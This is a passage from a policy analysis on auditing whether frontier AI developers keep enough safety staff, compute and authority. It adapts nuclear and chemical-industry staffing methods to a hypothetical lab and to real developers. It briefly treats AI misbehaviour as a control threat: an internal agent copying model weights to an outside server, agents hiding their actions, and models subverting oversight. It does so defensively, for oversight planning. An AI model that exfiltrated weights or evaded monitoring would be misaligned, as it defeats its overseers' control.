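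Resignations are harder to control than planned cuts because there is no proposal to review. The Forum acknowledges that a company may be unable to approve a change in advance when somebody leaves at short notice. It also reports that licensees still write many of their assessments after the change has happened, because senior managers do not follow the process. Larkfield could assess the effect of losing each hard-to-replace person before they resign, so that it has a plan ready.

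Absences can have the same effect as resignations. ONR's threshold for a formal risk assessment is a four-week absence, which is 40% of Larkfield's testing period, so the company would need a shorter limit, perhaps one week, during testing.

### The power to halt a change

According to ONR's *LC36* (2021), an earlier issue of its guide for inspectors, ONR does not routinely use its formal powers under Condition 36, such as the power to halt a change. It relies more on powers that licensees write into their own procedures, such as the rule that a Category 1 change needs ONR's agreement. These powers have no formal legal basis, but a licensee that ignored them would know ONR could still halt the change.

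A halt is useful only while the change is still under way. A regulator could stop Larkfield's next round of layoffs but could not bring back people who had already taken other jobs. ONR therefore expects a licensee planning redundancies to contact it before the legally required consultation with staff begins.

### Whether the remaining staff could handle an incident

A cut's category determines how closely to examine it, but not whether the remaining staff are enough. The chemical industry has a method for judging that. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned research on how to assess the risk of smaller operating teams after noticing that some chemical sites were shrinking theirs. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) set out the resulting method in Contract Research Report 348/2001. The method tests whether the staff could detect a dangerous incident,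 diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state in time.

The assessors first choose a set of incidents, which must include the worst cases for both consequences and workload. A small leak might be a harder test than a large one if it requires operators to do many things at once. For each incident, the assessors define where everyone is at the start and how quickly the situation gets worse. They may repeat the exercise for nights and weekends.

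They then work through eight sets of yes/no questions. In one set, they check whether the control-room operator ever leaves the room, and whether the longest absence exceeds the shortest time in which an incident could become unrecoverable. They also consider what would happen if the operator fell over while away. The arrangement fails if nothing reliable would alert the operator or somebody else.

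The second part of the method rates each of several matters, such as training, fatigue and operating procedures, on a ladder from poor practice to best practice. A site can't claim a higher rung until it has met all the lower ones. Brabazon and Conlin left out an overall score because a good result in one area could mask a poor one in another.

A company that wants to cut staff rates its current arrangements and then the proposed ones. It revises the plan until the new rating is at least as good as the current one, and repeats the assessment within six months of the change. The method can show that a team is too small, but it doesn't calculate the right size. A company that fails the assessment may be able to redistribute tasks or install better equipment instead of hiring.

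HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing lists the report as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) applies the method at Longford, the site of a fatal explosion in 1998.

There is less evidence that the method prevents accidents. Brabazon and Conlin tested it with HSE inspectors and in three case studies, mainly to see whether people could use it. One participant at an industry seminar found it "very subjective and dependent on the auditor". The researchers also found that accident reports seldom name staffing as a cause, though they suspected that investigators often took staffing levels for granted.

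### The method applied to an AI incident

Suppose one of Larkfield's internal AI agents starts copying a model's weights to an outside server at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The copy will take 90 minutes, and after that Larkfield cannot get the weights back. The company used to have one person watching security alerts and another watching its agents, but now one person does both jobs. The times below are invented:

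| Stage | Minutes with two people watching | Minutes with one |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: open the alert | 10 | 40 |
| Diagnose: reach an engineer and rule out a routine backup | 50 | 50 |
| Recover: cut off the agent's access | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 100 |

The old arrangement passes with 20 minutes to spare, and the new one fails by 10. Larkfield could bring back the second person, limit the speed of outgoing transfers so that the copy takes three hours, or let the person on watch cut off the agent before anyone diagnoses the problem. The last option would reduce the total to 50 minutes.

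The same method works for slower dangers. If a new model has a dangerous ability, the evaluators must find and confirm it before launch day, and somebody must then repair the model or delay the launch. A shortage of evaluators, chips or authority could make Larkfield fail.

The times are less certain than at a chemical plant. Larkfield can work out how long it takes to copy a file, but not how long a misbehaving agent would need to hide what it had done, so it should use pessimistic estimates. It should be equally cautious about how reliably its staff will perform. Brabazon and Conlin warn that one failure in 1,000 attempts at a complex task would be exceptional performance. A company also can't use the method to test itself against an incident nobody has imagined.

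### Six questions in order

An auditor could combine the nuclear rating procedure and the chemical industry's method into a single test. No regulator has adopted this version, which asks six questions:

1. **Function:** Which safety function does the change affect, and what does the baseline say it needs?
2. **Demand:** How much work will that function have to do?
3. **Remaining capacity:** What can the remaining people, chips and authority achieve in the worst foreseeable period?
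4. **Compensating measures:** What makes up for any shortfall?
5. **Cumulative effect:** Is there still enough capacity after counting other recent cuts?
6. **Reversibility:** If the decision proves wrong, could the company restore what it lost before the loss did harm?

The auditor should work out the shortfall before considering compensating measures, just as nuclear licensees rate a change without counting such measures. A measure should count only if it is ready when the cut takes effect, will work in the busiest period, and does not take people or chips from another safety function.

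If a shortfall remains after the fifth question, the cut is a breach, even if it can be reversed. When the other answers are uncertain, cuts that are harder to reverse should require stronger evidence. Larkfield could try a new meeting schedule and watch what happens, but before dismissing a team that took three years to recruit, it should have strong evidence that it can manage without them.

The next six cases apply the test to Larkfield, using invented figures throughout.

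### Case 1: evaluators cut from 52 to 40

The cut breaches the baseline because 40 evaluators can do only 280 person-weeks of testing in the ten weeks before a double launch, and the two models need 360. The team's low average workload over the year does not make up for this shortfall, because spare time in March does not help with a launch in June.

About 12 contractors could fill the gap of 80 person-weeks. They would count as a compensating measure if they had already worked through a release at Larkfield and were under contract for the right dates, but a plan to find contractors later would not be enough.

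If a binding rule prevented overlapping launches, the cut would no longer breach the baseline, because a single launch needs only 180 person-weeks. One launch still needs six people for the biological and chemical tests, so Larkfield could lose no more than six of the 12 people in that group, and it would have to keep the biologist who can judge laboratory methods.

### Case 2: a safety team dispersed into product groups

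Larkfield breaks up its team of 16 safeguards engineers and moves them into four product groups. Everyone keeps their job, and the former team leader still assigns the safeguards work. The independent reviewers who judge the safeguards stay outside the product groups.

In ten weeks, the 16 engineers can do 112 person-weeks of work. Retesting and repairing the safeguards for a double launch takes 80 person-weeks. The product groups may use up to a quarter of the engineers' time, which leaves at least 84 person-weeks. That is enough for the safeguards work, so the move does not breach the baseline.

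The margin is small, though, and a product manager with a deadline will be tempted to ask for more of the engineers' time. If product work took a third of it, only 75 person-weeks would be left and the cut would breach the baseline. Larkfield should check the engineers' timesheets during the first launch after the move. It could also track how many known ways around the safeguards are still unfixed, since a growing backlog would show the problem before it led to an incident.

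### Case 3: reserved compute lent out for six weeks

Larkfield lends all 10,000 of its reserved chips to another team for the first six weeks of testing before a double launch. The loan leaves the evaluators with 40,000 of the 80,000 chip-weeks the tests need. This is a breach, even though the chief executive approved the loan in writing and the other team returned the chips on time. Three two-week loans would have the same effect.

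The loan is easy to reverse, but its consequences may not be, because customers could have been using the models for a month by the time anyone notices the missing tests.

Postponing both launches by six weeks would reverse the verdict, because the evaluators would then have the chips for a full ten weeks.

### Case 4: the head of safety reports to the head of product

The move is a breach even though it removes no staff or chips, because it puts at risk the power to stop a dangerous release. The risk is greatest in the last few days before a launch. The head of product, who has the most to lose from a delay, can now lift a hold without telling the chief executive. Hiring more evaluators would not compensate for that change in authority.

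ONR gives a similar example. If a company downgrades its head of safety so that they no longer sit on the board or executive team, the board can lose its independent and authoritative source of safety advice.

The verdict would be the opposite if no one but the chief executive could lift a hold and the head of safety still reported to the board. Larkfield could make both changes in a day at almost no cost, so an auditor would have little reason to give it months to comply.

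### Case 5: ten resignations that nobody replaces

The ten people Larkfield lost were 0.4% of its workforce, but an auditor can learn very little from the number alone. Seven of them had worked on a finished research project, so losing them does not affect any current safety function. The other three, who left in March, May and July, were among the seven people who watched security alerts.

The six people who remained after March were just enough to staff the security seat around the clock. After May, five people could cover only 140 of the week's 168 hours. By July there were four, and the seat was empty for 56 hours a week.

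The breach began in May, although nobody at Larkfield made a decision that month. ONR's exception for like-for-like replacements would not apply, because Larkfield did not replace anyone. If trained contractors had filled the empty hours since May, there would have been no breach.

### Case 6: half the evaluators replaced by AI agents

Larkfield keeps 26 evaluators, who can do 182 of the 360 person-weeks of testing that a double launch needs. The agents have to save the other 178. If checking the agents' work uses up a quarter of the time they save, they must take over about 237 person-weeks, or two thirds of the total.

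Research on control rooms gives some reason to doubt that automation can offset a cut in staff. Brabazon and Conlin cite simulator studies reported by Sebok, in which computerised control rooms increased operators' workload, especially in smaller crews. They also cite Endsley and Kaber, who found that operators benefited when a computer carried out actions for them but did worse when it helped with higher-level thinking. These studies are more than 20 years old and did not involve AI agents, so they are a reason to measure how AI agents affect staff, not a prediction of the result. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) extends the chemical industry's method to automated plant.

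Agents could also share a blind spot and all miss the same flaw in every test, which 26 people with different training would be less likely to do.

This cut is a breach until Larkfield shows otherwise, because the burden of proof is on the company. Larkfield could do so with a trial that plants dangerous behaviours in two test models. The 26 evaluators who would stay, working with their agents, would have to find as many of these behaviours in ten weeks as the full team found in a similar trial. Larkfield should run the trial before anyone leaves, and keep the other 26 evaluators through at least one real double launch. For changes with serious potential consequences, ONR similarly recommends that a company keep the ability to reverse them for a suitable period.

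### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team when it merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, but the six questions apply either way.

The function is clear enough. It is to assess catastrophic risks, and shorter release cycles were probably adding to that work. The remaining capacity is harder to judge, because nobody appears to have lost a job, but senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the risks.

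This case resembles that of the dispersed safeguards engineers at Larkfield. Whether it breaches the baseline also depends on how much of their time these people spend on catastrophic risk in the weeks before a major release. OpenAI does not seem to have published that, or how much time the work needs. It is also unclear whom these people now report to. The public evidence is too thin to tell whether the merger is a breach.

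Under the nuclear procedure, OpenAI would have had to answer these questions before the merger. A change that affects a whole department is normally in Category 2, so a regulator would have had at least 20 working days to read the company's justification and ask for more.

### Anthropic's vacant board seat

A company can also lose authority without deciding to. On 7 October 2026, according to loops, one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant, so the chief executive's tie-break would have let the shareholder-elected directors outvote the Trust's. ONR expects licensees to treat changes in board membership as possible safety changes, and a vacancy can matter as much as a new director.

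The worst foreseeable period would be a dispute over a release that split those two groups.

At Anthropic, a tie-break on the board could not by itself settle a decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, because the Trust must separately approve any such decision. The Trust has no such vote on a release that Anthropic justifies in another way.

The vacant board seat would be a breach if Anthropic's baseline required a majority of Trust-elected directors for every release decision, but the company has not published a baseline. It is also unclear how long the seat had been empty, or whether the directors disagreed about a release during that time. A two-week gap with no release due would matter much less than a six-month gap that included a disputed launch.

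## What rules, access and evidence an outside judge has

An auditor putting the six questions to OpenAI or Anthropic would need a rule to judge the company by, access to its records and staff, and a way to check whether the records were accurate.

### What existing texts say about roles and resources

Several laws and voluntary commitments mention the people or resources that safety depends on, but few of them are precise enough for an auditor to find a breach:

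| Text | Key words | Could an auditor find a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "allocating appropriate resources" to those responsible for the most serious risks | Yes, if a whole kind of resource is missing, but rarely for a partial cut |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | Only in an extreme case, and nobody has the job of deciding |
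| California's SB 53 | "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the company's framework | Yes, if the company breaks a specific promise in its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | Probably the same |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Set up a safety team or similar structure | Only if the company has no such team |

"Appropriate" and "sufficient" are no vaguer than "adequate", the word in British nuclear law. But nuclear operators also have to document how they decided on their staffing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation cites a standard from the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, under which the number of staff a plant needs "shall be analysed in a systematic and documented way". An inspector can ask for that analysis, and an operator that cannot produce it fails to meet the standard even if it has plenty of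 staff. None of the AI texts clearly requires such an analysis, so an auditor would have to prove that the staffing itself was too low.

Under the EU code, an auditor who objected to Larkfield's cut from 52 evaluators to 40 would have to show that 40 was not appropriate. Larkfield could reply that its evaluators spend only 38% of their time on releases, and the auditor would have no document in which the company had said it needed more than 40. Leaving the evaluators without any chips would clearly breach the code, which lists computing power among the resources a developer must provide.

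The Seoul commitments date from an international AI summit in May 2024 and initially had 16 company signatories. The clause on resources covers what a company needs to keep its other promises, such as publishing and following a safety framework. This clause comes closer than the other texts to a general duty to staff safety work, but no regulator enforces it.

California's law sets no standard for staff or resources, but it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If Larkfield's framework promised 52 evaluators, a cut to 40 would break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The same cut would probably be legal if the framework promised only "suitably qualified teams", so companies have a reason to leave numbers out. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

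Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024. Unusually, these include having a safety team, but they do not specify how large or skilled the team should be.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The American accord of September 2026 is more specific about who should check a company's work. Both an internal team and an outside auditor are to check whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

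The accord originally had no dates. Stan lists the ones that the companies agreed with the White House in December:

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, skills and budget |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what counts as independent, and when the audit must finish |
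| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the standards must contain |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The last commitment is the weakest. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

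The accord still gives an auditor some ways to raise staffing problems. Many controls depend on people, so an auditor could reasonably find that a monitoring system is not operating as intended if nobody reads its alerts at night. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. At Larkfield, that would also let an auditor report a shortage of evaluators to directors without going through the head of product.

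But a company that ignored the auditor would not break any law. Mascellino notes that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord's auditing terms because they do not define who is qualified to carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, give it a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work.

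Desai has a commercial interest in this, as chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Rules that favoured accredited auditors would probably bring Schellman customers and could exclude small research groups that know more about AI models. But the criticism seems correct, and anyone can check it against the two-page accord.

### Why the nuclear regulator relies on indicators

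Even with a precise rule, an auditor would need evidence of whether staffing was adequate. One method is task analysis, which means breaking a job into steps and working out the time and skill each one takes. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation may expect task analysis for particular actions that a safety case depends on, but finds it impracticable for a whole staffing baseline and relies more on performance indicators.

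The same division would suit Larkfield. A detailed analysis of who does what when an agent starts copying weights at 2 a.m. would be worthwhile, because a few minutes could decide the outcome. A similar analysis of everything 52 evaluators do would take months, and the next model would make much of it obsolete. Indicators can also show whether a team is coping, which task analysis can only predict.

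ONR distinguishes leading indicators, which can warn of a failure before it happens, from lagging indicators, which record failures afterwards. It accepts lagging indicators as a way to learn, but only in addition to leading ones. Together, a licensee's indicators should show whether it has enough people with the right skills at the right time, and whether their work is keeping the site safe. ONR suggests measuring backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of the work.

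Here is how this might look for Larkfield's evaluation team over half a year, with invented figures:

| Indicator | Kind | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies among 52 posts | Leading | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Skills that only one person has | Leading | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tests more than two weeks overdue | Leading | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Average hours worked per week | Leading | 41 | 45 | 52 |
| Missed deadlines for reporting incidents | Lagging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
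| Serious incidents | Lagging | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the two lagging indicators could miss a staffing shortage. Serious incidents should be rare at any level of staffing, so both indicators could stay at zero until it was too late for hiring to help.

The hours and the overdue tests show how serious the problem is more clearly than the vacancies, which are only 8% of posts. In January, 51 people worked 41 hours a week each, or 2,091 hours in all. In July, 48 people worked 52 hours each, or 2,496. The team was working 19% more hours and still falling further behind, so the workload had probably grown. Filling the four vacancies might not be enough, and the baseline of 52 posts may be out of date.

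### Interviews, logs and exercises

Indicators can show an auditor where to look, but not always what is wrong. If 15 tests are overdue, the evaluators can explain whether they were waiting for chips, short of a biologist or busy helping a product team. An auditor should talk to them individually, without a manager present, and ask which tests they shortened as well as which they missed, because a shortened test would not appear in the backlog.

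An outside judge can use logs to check whether a company's records match what happened. Suppose Larkfield's rota has someone in the security seat every night in June, but according to the system log, nobody opened an alert between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. on nine of the 30 nights. There may have been no alerts during those hours, or the seat may have been empty. An unannounced exercise on another night would help settle which.

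Employees might also give evidence to the authorities without the company's permission. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. This could protect an employee who reported that the company had stopped testing for a dangerous ability, but an evaluator who only thought the team was too small might not be sure the law applied.

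### The inspection of Hinkley Point B

ONR's *Hinkley Point B* summarises a November 2025 inspection of the baseline at a power station in Somerset. The station had stopped generating electricity in 2022 and was preparing for a new "deconstruction organisation" and a future transfer of its site licence. Because the organisation was changing, the inspection is a better model for a frontier developer than an inspection of a plant in steady operation.

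ONR examined the proposals for the new organisation and how the site had updated and justified its baseline, managed its weaknesses and planned its resources. It judged the baseline realistic and the justification adequate, and found that staff understood the baseline posts and roles. Department managers took responsibility for the organisation's capability. Training compliance needed to improve, and the site was already working on this. ONR rated the site green for Condition 36.

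The inspectors focused on whether the company knew what it needed and was managing the gaps. An auditor at Larkfield could do the same by asking the head of each evaluation group to explain the group's headcount in the baseline. A manager who could not explain why the biological group needed 12 people would probably not notice if it became too small for its work.

The published summary does not give the number of posts or vacancies, or any indicator. ONR also told the licensee about several smaller improvements that it did not name in public. Readers therefore can't check the regulator's verdict. ONR's *Licence Condition 36* (2020), on an earlier inspection of the baseline at neighbouring Hinkley Point A, is even shorter. ONR found that the site met the required standards and gave it some advice.

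Two satisfactory results are weak evidence that such inspections can detect an inadequate baseline. ONR's decision on Sizewell C is better evidence, because it held back a licence partly over who employed the applicant's key staff and who controlled its safety policies.

### METR's access at Anthropic

No public body has ONR's powers over a frontier developer's staffing, but some developers have begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic gives them equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

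METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evidently, an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can still disagree with it in public.

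METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

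Both November publications cover how far AI is speeding up research and the risks that creates, not whether Anthropic has enough safety staff. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a broader role for embedded evaluators, writing that they would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That could include staffing, but only if Anthropic had made a commitment about it. Without one, METR could report that a team seemed small but would have no standard to measure it against.

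Compute comes closer to falling within METR's scope. Anthropic lists compute information among the things that are too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and its alternative is to give evaluators deep access. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures such as the share of research compute that goes to safety. If Anthropic promised a fixed reserve of compute, METR could probably check it.

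### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the description of what each will do. Among the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

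| Assessor | Subject | What it might reveal about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | Gaps in the monitoring of internal use |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | Failures that existing tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Thin tests, which may come from an overstretched team |
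| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Very little |

These assessments do not cover how many safety staff there are, whom they answer to or how much computing power they can use. The last column therefore describes symptoms rather than their causes. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests for deception were weak, it might not be able to tell whether OpenAI's evaluators lacked time, chips or good ideas.

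The rules on publication would also make a staffing audit difficult. Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor studying models can often find the same information in the data, but if three evaluators say privately that they skipped tests before a launch, there may be no other record of it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

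*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, since publishing it could help attackers. A staff shortage takes longer to fix, and a company could use the delay to move people into the understaffed team for a few weeks. An auditor should report the staffing they first found as well as any improvement.

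NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot. This could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

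### Proposals to audit the organisation

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to examine more than the finished model. Testing a model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. For many risks, a company's procedures and controls matter as much as the model. Apollo's examples include whether monitoring covers every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

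Both examples depend on staff. Monitoring that covers every deployment can still achieve little if it produces 500 alerts a day and staff can read only 200. Apollo's argument therefore supports an audit of staffing, although it mostly concerns access to models and development processes. Desai wants auditors to examine governance and internal controls as well as model behavior.

An audit of a safety baseline would need less sensitive access than most of METR's and Apollo's work. Larkfield's auditor would need private interviews and the organisation chart, rotas, timesheets, vacancy records, scheduler logs and written objections to releases. They could do most of the audit without access to a model's weights or training code. A developer nervous about embedded evaluators could start with this kind of audit.

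### Gaming the indicators

Managers may improve the indicators instead of the staffing. Larkfield could cut its vacancies from four to zero by abolishing the four empty posts. It could postpone the due dates of overdue tests, or send somebody on a two-day biology course and stop reporting that it depends on a single biologist. It could also reduce its reported incidents by no longer looking for them.

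An auditor can make vacancy figures harder to manipulate by counting vacancies against the approved baseline of 52 posts, so that abolishing a post does not remove the gap. Comparing several indicators also helps, because it is difficult to fake them all consistently. If the vacancies disappeared but people were still working 52 hours a week, the auditor would have good reason to ask what had changed.

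Random checks would expose posts that are filled only on paper. Suppose 13 of Larkfield's 52 evaluators spend their time on product work, and the auditor picks ten evaluators at random and reviews their last month of work in detail. The chance that all ten do evaluation work is only about 4%. The auditor has to choose the names, since a manager would naturally suggest the best ten.

Checks on how people spend their time would not catch a company that filled its safety roles with people who were not good enough at the work. A better test would be to plant a dangerous behaviour in a test model and see whether the team finds it, because a weak team would probably miss it however many hours it logged.

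### Confidentiality and independence

A developer also has legitimate reasons not to publish its baseline. A list of scarce specialists would help rivals recruit them, and a security rota could show an attacker when few staff were on duty. An auditor could see everything and publish only a verdict, as ONR did at Hinkley Point B. But people trust ONR's short summaries partly because it is a public regulator that can halt a change, and a private evaluator has no such power.

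Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there. A bank has no such power over the supervisors who work inside it, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

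METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that Gyges goes too far in dismissing it altogether, but the point about authority is sound. Until a regulator exists, Larkfield could reduce the problem by giving its auditor a fixed contract that only the independent board committee could end, and by sending that committee the unredacted report. The public version could state whether each safety function met its baseline and how many red entries had lasted more than three months, since neither would help a thief or a recruiter much.

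### Whether the judge knows enough

An auditor may also lack the expertise to recognise a bad justification. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand models and professional auditors understand controls, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

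Much of a baseline audit needs no special knowledge of AI. Any competent auditor can find out whether a rota has gaps, who can lift a hold on a launch, or whether the company lent out its reserved chips. Expert judgement matters most for the estimates behind the numbers, such as Larkfield's 180 person-weeks of testing per release, and for deciding whether a specialist is good enough. A team of auditors and AI experts could divide the work this way.

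The experts may be hard to find. If all six companies that signed the accord wanted six embedded evaluators each, they would need 36 people, more than METR's entire estimated staff in 2025. Many other candidates work for the developers or used to. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These would help, but long cooling-off periods would make the shortage worse.

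An auditor who worked at several developers could compare them, which would be an advantage over each developer's own experts. If Larkfield budgeted 180 person-weeks to test each model and three rivals with similar models each needed about 300, the auditor could ask why Larkfield's figure was so low, even without knowing the right one.
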